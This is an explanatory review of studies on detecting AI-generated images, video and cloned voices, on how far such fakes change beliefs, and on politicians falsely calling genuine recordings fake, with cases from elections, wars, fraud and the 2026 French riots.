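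In the earlier example of the bribed mayors, when fakes were common, there were 50 genuine videos and 495 fakes. If viewers threw out every video that looked fake to them, they would lose about 12 genuine videos and keep about 38, along with about 235 fakes. The chance that a remaining video was real would rise from 9% to 14%.

### Photographs of damaged goods

Most disputes that depend on a picture are about everyday things, such as a dented car or a parcel of spoiled food. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) tested images of this kind. Their collection, SLED-1400, pairs 200 real photographs with 1,200 images that six generators made from written descriptions of the photographs. In the study, 136 people without forensic training each judged 20 images, half of them real.

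Participants were right 64.8% of the time, and mistook real photographs for generated images about as often as the reverse. They caught 93.0% of the images from Qwen-Image-Plus, but only 51.0% from Flux-2-Max and 48.5% from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. The researchers compare these last two results with 50% and call them indistinguishable from chance. A fairer comparison is with the 35.8% of real photographs that participants called fake, which suggests they probably had a slight ability to detect images from these two models. But a person's judgment that an image looks real is still weak evidence, because participants were only about 1.2 times as likely to judge a real photograph real as an image from Gemini-3-Pro-Image.

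People misjudged real receipts more often than any other kind of genuine photograph, calling 51.3% of them fake. The reasons they wrote down were creases, warped paper and uneven text, which are all normal in a photographed receipt. The fastest fifth of answers were 72.0% correct and the slowest fifth 60.6%, probably because people spent longer on images they couldn't decide about.

Tan and colleagues also showed all 1,400 images to four general-purpose AI models. None of them called a real photograph fake. On average, they caught 44.1% of the generated images, and just 5.9% of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. One of the models, Gemini 3 Flash, had an overall accuracy of 63.8%, almost the same as the human figure, but its pattern of errors was very different. It made mistakes only on generated images, missing 42% of them.

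A verdict of "fake" from one of these models is therefore strong evidence. The true error rate could still be about 1.5% despite zero errors on 200 photographs, but the verdict would then still have a ratio of nearly 30. A verdict of "real" has a ratio of only 1.06 against the best generator, so a chatbot's statement that a suspicious photograph looks authentic is almost no evidence that it is.

Part of the problem is that the models' threshold for calling an image generated is too high. When the researchers used each answer and its stated confidence to rank images by how likely they were to be generated, Gemini 3 Flash ranked a generated image above a real one 81% of the time, compared with 69% for people. The models' confidence ratings evidently contained information that their answers alone did not. Developers have since released newer models, which may perform better or use a different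 threshold.

Models of this kind tend to miss the same images, so adding more of them would help less than if their errors were independent. All four missed the same 38.8% of the generated images, compared with about 10% expected from independent errors. People's errors overlapped much less with the models'. One person rejected a picture of burnt toast with fresh tomatoes because nobody would serve the two together, while all four models classified it as real with high confidence. Still, most people and most models were both wrong on 15.2% of the images.

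### Cloned voices

A voice clone can deceive by sounding human or by sounding like a particular person. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) tested both with clones of 220 speakers, made with a commercial service that costs as little as $5 a month. When 300 listeners judged single clips, they recognised 67.4% of the real voices as real and 60.8% of the clones as fake. They did better with longer clips and unscripted speech, which suggests that short, scripted messages make voice fraud easier.

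Another 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, they said yes about 80% of the time. When the clips came from two real speakers with similar voices, the typical listener said yes only 11% of the time.

*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) found a weaker likeness between cloned and real voices, using 1,290 listeners and the voices of 100 public figures. Listeners judged a clone and a real recording to be the same person in 59% of answers, compared with only 69% for two real recordings of one person from different occasions. People's voices vary enough from day to day that a clone's small flaws can pass as ordinary variation. In most trials the listeners did not recognise the speaker, so these results may not hold for a parent listening to a child.

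In the study by Lavan and colleagues, listeners called 62% of real voices and 58% of clones human, so their ability to tell the two apart (d′ = 0.10) was indistinguishable from zero. They could still pick out generic computer voices. The researchers had removed breaths and hesitations from the real recordings and flaws from the generated ones, which probably made the task harder than with raw audio. People did even worse in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), getting only 37.5% of scam-call clips right, but the study had only 22 participants.

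### How results vary between tests

People do well in some tests. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) report an average accuracy of 85.2% among 1,664 people who judged portraits online. The generated portraits came from the July 2025 versions of ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3. Two thirds of the pool was generated, so someone who always answered "AI" could expect to score about 67%, which is still well below the participants' average. Accuracy fell by about 0.6 percentage points per year of age on phones and 0.2 on computers.

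Results for video depend just as much on the material. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 87 people 36 silent clips of film scenes, historical footage and nature, half of them generated. Viewers were right 60% of the time. They caught 79% of the clips generated from still images, which were the easiest fakes to spot in this study, but some clips of this kind were the hardest to spot in DF26. The two tests covered different subjects and used different versions of the LTX generator for these clips.

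In a test by Sarfraz and colleagues, viewers answered "AI" for 36% of the real clips and about 57% of the generated ones, which is less than half of all answers. These figures don't support the researchers' conclusion that viewers leaned towards assuming clips were synthetic, at least for the test as a whole. Viewers leaned that way only with real nature scenes, calling about 52% of them AI, perhaps because unusually beautiful landscapes now look generated.

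The table uses one scale to compare the tests that report both rates. Its last column shows how confident viewers or listeners should be that something is real after they judge it real, if they started with even odds.

| Test | Real items accepted (%) | Generated items caught (%) | Likelihood ratio of "real" | Belief from even odds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shykula and colleagues, people speaking | 76.0 | 52.6 | 1.6 | 62 |
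| Sarfraz and colleagues, mixed video | 64 | 57 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Tan and colleagues, all six image generators | 64.2 | 65.4 | 1.9 | 65 |
| Tan and colleagues, Gemini-3-Pro-Image only | 64.2 | 48.5 | 1.2 | 55 |
| Barrington and colleagues, voice clones | 67.4 | 60.8 | 1.7 | 63 |
| Lavan and colleagues, voice clones | 62 | 42 | 1.1 | 52 |

Reviews of the wider literature also find that people are poor at telling generated media from real media. In *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, Ramos (2026) collected 30 studies published in 2025 and 2026, most of them on written text. Only 8 of their 34 accuracy figures were clearly above 50%. These included all three figures for voices and three of the seven for images, and Ramos concludes that people find voices somewhat easier. Three studies are weak evidence for that, especially since listeners in one of them, by Lavan and colleagues, could hardly tell cloned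 voices from real ones. Ramos also calculated the margins of error from the number of raters, ignoring how many items each rater judged. This makes the margins too wide and may make a small ability to tell the difference look like guessing.

### Why detectors fail on new generators

A detector is usually a neural network that learns from clips labelled real or fake, then scores each new clip for how fake it seems. Researchers often summarise its performance with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance, in per cent, that the detector gives a randomly chosen generated clip a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. A perfect detector gets 100, and random guessing gets 50. The AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off between "real" and "fake", so it measures sensitivity without response bias.

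Shykula and colleagues tested nine recent detectors trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of real videos in which software had swapped or altered the faces. The detectors' AUROC scores ranged from 75.6 to 94.3 on a newer collection of face swaps and animated faces, but only from 44.0 to 69.7 on DF26. The detector that had scored 94.3 fell to 49.8 on DF26.

A detector learns whatever patterns separate the real and fake examples in its training data. In face-swap videos, one such pattern might be a faint seam where the new face meets the old head. A fully generated video has no such seam because the same process produces the face, the head and the room, so a detector that relies on seams will find no flaw in it. Eight of the nine detectors scored below 50 on clips from Veo 3.1, meaning they usually rated the generated clip as more genuine than the real one.

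The researchers checked this explanation by retraining the best detector on real and fake clips of official statements, with all the fakes from one new generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5, and then testing it on other kinds of scene. Its AUROC rose from 76.6 to 95.6 on Veo 3.1 and from 66.5 to 96.8 on Grok Imagine, although it had not been trained on clips from either. Outdated training data therefore explains much of the failure. But the score on Kling 3.0 did not improve. Retraining on LTX 2.3 instead lowered the average across generators, and nobody could have known in advance which generator's clips would make the best training data.

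Detectors also use different clues than people do. Three of the nine detectors scored about 80 or more on the LTX 2.3 clips that people could not tell from real ones. Eight of the nine scored below 50 on the Grok Imagine clips, which people caught most easily.

Detectors scored well in older tests, but on familiar kinds of fakes. Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling the Mind Twice*, cite detectors that got 87.5% to 97.5% right on an older set of deepfakes, where people got 63.3%. For speech, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) reports 94.5% for a detector and 68.7% for people, down from 95.5% and 72.8% in a 2021 study, and warns that such detectors do poorly on unfamiliar kinds of fakes. Tan and colleagues tried three specialised image detectors, which caught 0%, 1.2% and 9.2% of the generated images. A different cut-off might have raised those figures, since the detectors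 rarely flagged any image, real or generated.

Social media platforms compress and resize files, which can erase the faint traces that detectors need. A forger can also test versions of a fake on public detectors and keep only those that pass. Hany Farid, who has built detectors for years, now says deepfakes evade some of his own, according to Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026).

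### Training and group judgment

Training helps people somewhat. In the study by Hashmi and colleagues, 110 people judged 40 videos from each of two older deepfake collections, were told the right answer after each one, and then judged the same videos again. Accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.0% on one collection and from 59.5% to 68.2% on the other. These gains are small given that people had already been told the answers, and the second round didn't test whether they would do better on new videos. They missed fewer fakes but called real videos fake as often as before. They also overestimated their accuracy by about 12 points.

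*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports on a 30-minute session in 2024 in which an expert showed American intelligence analysts patterns in 50 generated and 7 real images. The analysts then became better at telling the two apart. The paper notes that earlier visual training had helped people detect fakes but had not helped them recognize real images. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief practice changed how listeners' brains responded to fake voices but did not improve their answers. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviews earlier work on faces and describes the gains from training as modest and unstable.

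Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, found that people with exceptional face recognition skills were better than others at spotting faces made by older generators. Like a detector trained on old fakes, a course that teaches people to look for odd hands or smeared backgrounds stops being useful when generators stop making those mistakes.

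Groups may do better than individuals. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, studied r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where members debate whether a picture or video is real. In 285 posts, the poster already knew the answer and revealed it later. The group was right on 72.3% of these posts, but it judged 24 of the 119 generated items to be real and 55 of the 166 real items to be generated. It was therefore about 3.3 times as likely to call a real item real as to call a generated item real. If an item had a 50% chance of being real beforehand, a group verdict of "real" would raise that chance to 77%.

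That is better than every figure in the table above, but the comparison is rough because the forum attracts enthusiasts, they chose the items themselves, and nobody independently checked the answers. Members also grew more suspicious over the year. The odds that they would call a real item AI rose by about 16% a month, but they also caught somewhat more of the generated items, so their overall accuracy hardly changed.

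### What context adds

Only about 4% of the forum's comments tried to trace an item to its source. Most discussed things like lighting, hands and texture. But Elmas found that source-tracing was 4.3 times as common in the summaries of each group's reasoning as in the comments, so groups seem to pick up on the rare comment from someone who found the original.

Information from outside a file can show whether it is real, even when a fake has no visible flaw. If the same photograph appeared in a 2015 newspaper, no current generator made it. A viewer can also compare the buildings in a video with street photographs of the place where it was supposedly filmed, check that day's weather, and ask who posted it first and whether they were in a position to film it. Watermarks and provenance records are meant to attach some of this information to the file itself.

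Other recordings can be especially valuable. Suppose a video shows an explosion in a busy square, and a second video from an unconnected witness shows it from another side. The second video might have a 50% chance of appearing if the explosion happened and a 5% chance if somebody had staged the first one, since few forgers would also fake a second video. These invented figures give a ratio of 10. Combined with the ratio of 1.6 from a viewer's impression, that raises the probability that the explosion happened from 50% to about 94%. If the same person supplied both videos, the second would add much less, because someone who can generate one angle can generate two. If the square was crowded and no other video ever appears, the first is less likely to be real.

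Tan and colleagues note that courts normally have testimony, other exhibits and a record of who handled the evidence. Laboratory tests leave out this kind of context, so they may underestimate how well people can detect fakes when they have time to investigate. They may also overestimate how well people detect fakes while scrolling, because participants know that some items are fake and are looking for them.

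People have the least context for judging whether media is real when they receive it in private. When a phone call seems to come from a relative in trouble, there are no other witnesses and no earlier copy to find, and the caller presses for a quick decision. The listener can still hang up and call the relative on a number they already have, which works equally well however good the voice clone is.

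## Do fabricated pictures and recordings change what people believe?

Fake recordings convince many people of things that never happened, and they can lower viewers' opinion of a politician even when the viewers suspect a fake. In most experiments, though, a fake video has deceived people about as often as the same story in text. Outside the laboratory, the harm is clearest in fraud, where one deceived person can lose a lot of money. For elections and wars, the available figures mostly show how many people saw a fake, which is weak evidence of how many believed it or acted on it.

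### Believing a clip and changing one's mind

A viewer can accept a recording as genuine without changing their opinions. Someone who watches Senator Bernie Sanders call for free public college may be certain that he said it and still oppose the idea. Even an obviously fake clip can make a viewer like a politician a little less. Experiments therefore need to measure separately whether viewers believe a clip and whether it changes their opinions.

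*The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) compared genuine video clips with written transcripts. The researchers showed 7,609 Americans a selection from 72 political advertisements and popular videos about COVID-19. For each item, participants randomly received the video, a detailed transcript or nothing. Those who watched the video were more confident that the events had really taken place than those who read the transcript, by 0.26 standard deviations for the advertisements and 0.28 for the COVID-19 videos. Video's advantage in changing attitudes was smaller, at 0.08 and 0.11 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 30, these advantages are about 8 points for belief and 3 points for persuasion.

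In the advertising experiment, reading a transcript of the video shifted attitudes by 0.07 standard deviations compared with seeing nothing, and watching the video had roughly twice that effect. Both effects are small, and a well-written article might have shifted attitudes more than a transcript did.

Tests that use clips about policy may understate what a fake can do, because learning that Sanders supports a proposal is not much of a reason to agree with it. A scandal gives people more reason to change their opinion, since anyone who believes that a politician took a bribe should think less of them. In autumn 2020, Barari, Lucas and Munger, in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, tested an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, who had run for the Democratic presidential nomination. Their 5,724 American participants scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed, where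 some encountered the scandal as a deepfake video, an audio clip or text. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, the video deceived 42% of people, the audio 44% and the text 42%. The video made people dislike Warren more, but its effect was not detectably larger than that of the text or an ordinary attack advertisement.

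People were also better at spotting outrageous fakes. When the same participants later sorted real clips from fake ones, 89% spotted a fake in which Donald Trump resigned. The fake they missed most often, which only 21% spotted, showed Hillary Clinton making an uncontroversial point about a tax plan and would have done her little harm.

Most newer comparisons also find little or no advantage for video. In *Let's Get Reel*, an AI-generated video changed views on foreign policy no more than a long written version, and slightly less than text with AI-generated pictures. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) found that homemade deepfakes gave people false memories of invented scandals and sometimes cut their stated intention to vote for the politician by up to 20%. However, the deepfakes were not consistently more effective than text.

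The main exception is *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025), an experiment with 2,085 people. Fake videos that suggested a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal hurt an innocent politician's reputation, while text-only fakes did not. Videos made with conventional editing did as much damage as deepfakes. If video does harm reputations more than text does, forgers could already exploit that before AI, and AI lets them do so more cheaply and more often.

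Amacher, Banner and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security*, asked 632 Americans how they would vote on a fictional housing measure, showed them a real or AI-generated video for or against it, and asked again. The real and generated videos changed people's answers by about the same amount. But every participant saw a video, and the researchers counted changes in either direction, so they counted ordinary wavering as influence. The experiment suggests that an artificial speaker is no less effective than a real one, but it can't show how much either one changes people's votes.

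### Viewers who know or suspect that a clip is fake

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, found that about half of the people who were warned that a video was fake still relied on it. In principle, a reliable warning should cancel the video's effect. Someone who knows that a confession is fabricated has no more reason than before to think the person guilty, unless forgers tend to pick guilty people.

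In the first two experiments, Americans watched a fictional local official, John Carter, admit in a bar that he had taken a bribe. In the third, British participants watched a fictional vegan influencer confess to eating meat. Some participants first read a warning that this particular video was a deepfake. In the bribery experiments, a control group saw a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the confession. The table shows the percentage of each group who judged the person guilty and gave the video as a reason.

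| Experiment | Control group | Deepfake, no warning | Deepfake, specific warning | Saw a warning and accepted that the video was fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe, 2022 | 12 | – | 53 | 54 |
| Bribe, 2023 | 10 | 87 | 47 | 45 |
| Meat, 2024 | – | 88 | 56 | 50 |

(In the 2023 experiment, the last column includes people who had only read a general warning that deepfakes exist.)

The warning helped a good deal, but the last column shows that people who accepted that the video was fake relied on it almost as much as everyone who had received the specific warning. This is puzzling, because accepting that the video was fake should have made a large difference if they were treating it as evidence. The groups were small, with 30 to 52 people each, and probably included some who thought only that the video was "maybe" a deepfake.

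The researchers can't rule out the alternative explanation that participants were answering a question about a story. Carter did not exist, so nothing outside the script could settle whether he was guilty. People who see a character confess in a film conclude that he did it, even though they know the film is fiction. Participants' written explanations gave no sign that they were thinking this way, though they may not have thought to mention it.

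*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with a larger sample. In the first experiment, 1,250 British participants read about a fictional hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake in which a witness named a local politician as the driver. A warning greatly reduced suspicion of the politician, but people who received it were still more suspicious than those who had only read about the accident. The warning said that the content was "likely" to be false, so a little remaining suspicion was not unreasonable.

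*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a 2021 study by Michael Hameleers and colleagues that used real politicians rather than invented ones. More than 3,000 American and Dutch adults each watched either a genuine political address or a fake. The American fake showed Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the people who stormed the US Capitol, and the Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate politician, giving an anti-immigrant speech. Viewers found the fakes much less believable than the genuine addresses, but their opinion of both politicians still fell, especially among supporters. Their views on the issues did not change, and most of the damage to the politicians' reputations had faded by the end of the week.

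Part of that fall could be reasonable. A supporter who thinks there is a one in five chance that Pelosi said it has some reason to think slightly less of her. However, fact-checks made people even less likely to believe the videos but did not repair the politicians' reputations, so some of the damage may not depend on belief. In Dan's experiment, by contrast, a journalistic fact-check reduced the damage and in some cases removed it. This may be because Dan's scandals were more plausible. If the harm came mainly from people believing them, correcting the belief would undo it. Few people believed the Pelosi video in the first place, so there was less belief to correct.

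### Campaign advertisements in the 2026 US midterms

By 4 September 2026, two months before the midterm elections, the Wesleyan Media Project had found at least 164 political ads made or enhanced with AI, with just under $80 million spent on them. It attributed 80% of the ads to Republican candidates or groups that support them and 11% to the Democratic side (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). Campaigns for Congress and governor had spent just under $3 billion on all advertising by 9 August (Wesleyan Media Project, *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living*), so the known AI ads accounted for roughly 3% of spending, though the project stresses that it missed some.

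The share of AI ads with a disclaimer fell as the ads multiplied. It was 48% in May, when the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* covered only 33 AI ads, and 31% by September. The true share is probably lower, because the project finds some AI ads by searching for disclaimers.

Campaigns have a reason not to label AI content. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* describes a study by a political consultants' foundation in which voters were more distrustful of videos with an AI disclaimer. State laws on AI content seem to have had little effect on campaigns so far. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) analysed websites, emails and posts from the campaigns of 12,977 candidates between 2023 and 2025. Candidates in states with such laws used modestly less AI content in federal races, but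 not in state or local ones. Most of the laws cover only "materially deceptive" content, so campaigns could probably use much of this material legally without a label.

Several of these ads depicted James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. In one from the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee, a lifelike AI version of Talarico recites social media posts that he wrote years earlier, as The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* reports. The words "AI-generated" appear in small type in a corner. Talarico's opponent, Ken Paxton, released an ad in which an AI version of Talarico gives a monologue on subjects including religion and biological sex. The monologue was based on real remarks, but the ad changed some of the wording and dropped some of the context, according to Walker (2026) in *Welcome to the AI election where your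 eyes lie to you*. Citizens for Sanity, a conservative group, invented whole scenes. In one, Talarico wears a dress and sings about transgender children, according to Tuquero (2026) in *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims*.

These ads could mislead people in different ways. A viewer who took the first for a recording would be wrong that Talarico had filmed it, but right about what he had written. Paxton's ad could leave viewers with a false idea of what Talarico had said, as an ordinary misquotation could. Probably few people thought he had really sung in a dress, but some may have come away with a false idea of his policies or a vague dislike of him. A survey that asked only whether viewers thought the videos were real would miss most of these effects.

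The reports on these ads do not measure any of those effects. Tuquero notes that people viewed the singing ad millions of times, which measures only its reach. No one can work out one ad's effect from the election result either, because ad spending in the Texas Senate race exceeded $112 million between 8 and 27 September alone (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026). Campaigns also choose their audiences, so people who saw an ad differ from people who did not.

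A randomised experiment would solve the second problem, but in a close race it would need about 39,000 voters in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference in support. An ad could therefore decide a very close election without anyone being able to prove it. It would be just as hard to prove that an ad had no effect. Gueorguieva and colleagues mention a candidate for mayor in Louisiana who blamed his defeat partly on a deepfake ad. He may have been right, but nobody can check how the election would have gone without the ad.

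Some election fakes are easier to study because they are meant to prompt a specific action. In January 2024, about 20,000 people in New Hampshire received a phone call in which a fake Joe Biden encouraged them not to vote in the state's primary, according to Washington University in St. Louis. That figure alone isn't enough to tell whether anyone stayed home, but with a list of the numbers called, researchers could compare those people's turnout with that of similar voters.

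### Wartime fakes

In March 2022, weeks after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a deepfake appeared to show President Volodymyr Zelensky telling his people to surrender. Clark and Lewandowsky call this a near miss because the video was too crude to fool many people.

Newer fakes have targeted less prominent figures. In August 2026, gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* reported on clips in which two Ukrainian lawmakers appeared to call for surrender and peace talks. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found that the clips got about 130,000 views in two weeks on pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. One person may account for several views, and many followers of such channels may already support Russia. The figure doesn't show how many viewers were Ukrainian or whether any of them believed the clips. The article suggests that even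 a brief viewing could weaken trust in the lawmakers' real statements, but it gives no measurements of this.

A wartime forger may not need AI, because there is so much genuine footage to relabel. In *Beyond textual disinformation*, Hameleers and van der Meer (2026) showed 982 Americans false stories as text, AI-generated material or video. Participants found the story about the invasion of Ukraine more credible as video than as text or images, and the researchers point to videos placed out of context as a plausible kind of false evidence. The format made no difference for the story about the disappearance of flight MH370, so results from one subject may not apply to another.

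Other fakes may work as mockery even if nobody believes them. *The Spread of Deepfakes in Digital Networks* (Tonello et al.) describes a widely shared fake picture of European leaders sitting obediently in a queue to see President Trump during talks about Ukraine in August 2025. The leaders really had gone to Washington to meet him, so the picture could make them look weak without misleading anyone about where they had been.

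All these fakes were aimed at large audiences, but a forged order to a single military unit could do serious harm by deceiving one commander for an hour.

### Impersonation fraud

Fraudsters need to deceive only one person. In February 2024, Hong Kong police announced that an employee of a multinational company had transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the chief financial officer and other colleagues were deepfakes. The engineering firm Arup later confirmed that it was the company. According to the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, criminals have also used deepfakes to cheat banks and to demand ransoms for relatives they falsely claimed to have kidnapped.

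Fraud can be profitable even at a low success rate. Suppose a criminal calls 10,000 people with cloned voices and one in a thousand pays $5,000. The criminal takes $50,000 from ten people. A political fake that changed the votes of one viewer in a thousand would gain ten votes from an audience of the same size, which would matter only in an extremely close race.

A false belief can do harm even if it doesn't last. A voter who sees a fake a month before an election may hear a correction or forget about it, which helps protect the politician's reputation. A parent tricked into paying a ransom may learn the truth ten minutes later, when their child answers the phone, but by then the money has often gone.

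It is also easier to establish what happened. The bank has a record of the payment, the victim can explain why they made it, and the person whose voice the criminal cloned can confirm that they never called. This evidence can show that the fake caused the loss without a survey of thousands of people.

It is harder to say how much fraud AI adds. Criminals were posing as relatives and company directors long before voice cloning, and some of today's victims would have fallen for an ordinary phone call or email. Cloned voices probably do make such calls more successful, since listeners in the study by Barrington and colleagues usually thought a clone and the real speaker were the same person. To measure the difference, researchers would need to know how often fraudulent calls succeed with and without a cloned voice, which criminals are best placed to know.

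## Do people stop believing genuine recordings?

Some people dismiss genuine recordings as AI-generated, but so far mostly ones they already had a reason to doubt or dislike. Politicians who falsely call a damaging story fabricated gain support when the story is in writing, but the evidence on video is mixed. General warnings about fakes make people more suspicious of real footage too. When a German newspaper reminded its readers how hard fakes are to spot, they trusted the news less but visited the paper more.

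### How a false denial can work

Politicians sought a liar's dividend by calling genuine evidence fake before convincing deepfakes were common. In 2017, Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, dismissed images of police violence in Catalonia as fake. That year, the American mayor Jim Fouts said that recordings of him insulting women and Black people were phony, although experts had confirmed they were genuine.

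Dastis created uncertainty about the facts by saying that he had seen fake photos dating back to 2012 and asking people to be patient. A listener who accepts this only has to decide that it is too early to judge, not that the violence never happened. Fouts instead rallied his supporters against an alleged smear by accusing his opponents of releasing the tapes to hijack a Martin Luther King Day ceremony. That gave supporters a reason to stay loyal and someone else to blame.

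Wrongly calling a genuine recording a deepfake can also do harm when nobody is covering up a scandal. In Gabon in 2019, the allegation that a video of the president looking healthy was a deepfake helped set off a failed military coup.

How much a denial should sway a careful listener depends on how often innocent and guilty people make one. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95% of people framed by a fake video would call it fake, but only 10% of people caught by a genuine video would do the same. The denial is then 9.5 times as likely from an innocent person as from a guilty one. If half of the guilty start calling genuine videos fake, the ratio falls to 1.9. Lying about genuine videos should therefore become less useful as more guilty people do it, provided that listeners notice.

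### The first experiments

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran the first experiments on the liar's dividend. The five experiments involved 15,287 Americans and ran from February 2021 to November 2022. Participants learned about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had said something offensive or embarrassing. Most read about it, but in two of the experiments some watched a video instead. In four of the experiments, participants then saw either no response from the politician or a statement, written by the researchers, in which the politician called the story misinformation. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and the other blamed political opponents.

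When the scandal was in text, the first version raised support for the politician by an average of 0.17 standard deviations and the second by 0.21. In the first experiment, 44% of people who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician. Among those who read a false denial, the figure was 32 to 34%.

The denials mostly failed against video. Only one of four comparisons found a benefit, a gain of 0.14 standard deviations for the statement that blamed opponents. That was in November 2022, just after the midterm elections, when party feeling may have been stronger. By then, the share of people who had never heard of deepfakes had also dropped to 8%, from 22% in the first experiment. But a single positive result could be a fluke. The comparison between text and video isn't quite fair either, because the politician only had to deny the written story but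 had to claim that the video was fake.

The denials worked across party lines. Blaming opponents raised support by 0.28 standard deviations within the politician's own party and by 0.17 in the other party. The effect on belief in the scandal was less clear. Most of the experiments found no change, but the last one used a more precise question, whether the politician "really said" the words, and the share who thought so fell from 44% to about 35%.

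One of the experiments compared the statement about uncertainty with an apology and with a plain denial that did not mention misinformation. The statement produced 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology but only 0.06 more than the plain denial, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Politicians have always been able to deny wrongdoing, so much of the liar's dividend may be older than AI. Plain denials may also work better now that most people have heard of fake news, but the experiment could not test this. In another experiment, a fact-check that rejected the politician's claim eliminated the small gain in support.

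### A benefit against video

Grohmann, Halle and Appel, in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found a large benefit from calling genuine video a deepfake. They showed participants one of two real clips of an American state politician with slurred speech, and asked them to imagine seeing it on social media with the claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read a made-up statement in which the politician either called the clip a deepfake or apologised. They rated the politician's leadership ability 1.2 points higher on a 7-point scale after the deepfake claim than after the apology.

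The table compares this experiment with the earlier ones that used video.

| | Schiff and colleagues | Grohmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | February 2021 and November 2022 | Early 2024 |
| Participants who saw video | 3,467 Americans | 182 people in a German sample, mostly students |
| Scandal | Offensive or embarrassing remarks | Apparent drunkenness at work |
| False denial compared with | No response | An apology |
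| Outcome | Support for the politician | Perceived leadership ability |
| Effect of a claim that stressed uncertainty | None detected | About 1 standard deviation |

The apology probably explains much of the difference. A slurred speech could be due to illness or tiredness, but a politician who apologises rules those explanations out. No group saw the clip without a statement, so the experiment can't separate what politicians gain by lying from what they lose by confessing. The researchers estimated that only 0.2 of the 1.2 points, about a sixth, came from people thinking that the clip was manipulated.

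However, the deepfake claim did change how people judged the clip itself. On a scale from 1 (not manipulated) to 7 (manipulated), the average rating for one politician's clip was 5.2 after the deepfake claim and 4.1 after the apology. For the other politician's clip, the ratings were 4.1 and 3.3. People who read the first politician's apology were still undecided, on average, about whether the clip was real, even though it was genuine and the politician had just admitted to what it showed. Participants read a definition of deepfakes before answering, which may have made them more suspicious.

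The date may also matter, because generated video improved a great deal between 2022 and 2024. Familiarity may matter too. Grohmann and colleagues point out that half of the videos in the American experiments were somewhat familiar to participants, and people tend to find familiar information more believable. They avoided this problem by choosing politicians whom a German audience would not know, but this meant that no participant could vote for the politicians or had any loyalty to them. An experiment that showed voters a new video of their own politician, and gave one group no response, would help to settle which of these differences matters.

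### Real riots and generated pictures

In October 2026, protests in France over education spending and the cost of living turned into riots. On 21 October, President Emmanuel Macron said that AI-generated images showed "scenes that never actually happened in France". He did not identify the images or explain how he knew they were false, according to *Macron blasts ‘stupid’ claims by Trump, others blaming Muslims migrants for riots* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

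There were fakes for him to complain about. Two days earlier, *Pancartes truffées de fautes, Panthère rose, personnes âgées dénudées* (Loupia, 2026) had described popular accounts that mixed AI-made pictures with real photographs of the protests. Politicians and a police union had shared some of the pictures without checking them. The table lists pictures and videos that the Australian news agency AAP investigated, as reported in *Photo of couple stripped bare in Paris riots is an AI-generated fake* (Summers) and *Fake footage of French riots spreads online* (Lee and Summers).

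| What it seemed to show | What it was | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An elderly couple whom rioters had robbed and stripped to their underwear | AI-generated picture | Hidden watermark; the account that posted it confirmed this |
| Paris burning, seen from the air | AI-generated picture | Hidden watermark |
| Migrants hanging flags on the Eiffel Tower | AI-generated video | Meta's detection tool; visible errors |
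| Looters emptying a French sports shop | Genuine video of Los Angeles in 2023 | News reports from the time |
| Street sellers with goods looted in France | Genuine video of Madrid | Original post, from five days before the riots |

A test for AI would not have flagged the last two videos, although the posts that shared them were as misleading as the others. Information about the videos' origin and date exposed the posts.

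An AI-generated picture showed an elderly French couple who had supposedly been stripped and robbed during riots. The picture isn't evidence for or against a real attack, and fact-checkers never established whether one happened. Full Fact's *Photo of elderly French couple ‘stripped and robbed’ during riots is AI* (2026) found no official report of one, and Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) called the incident unconfirmed.

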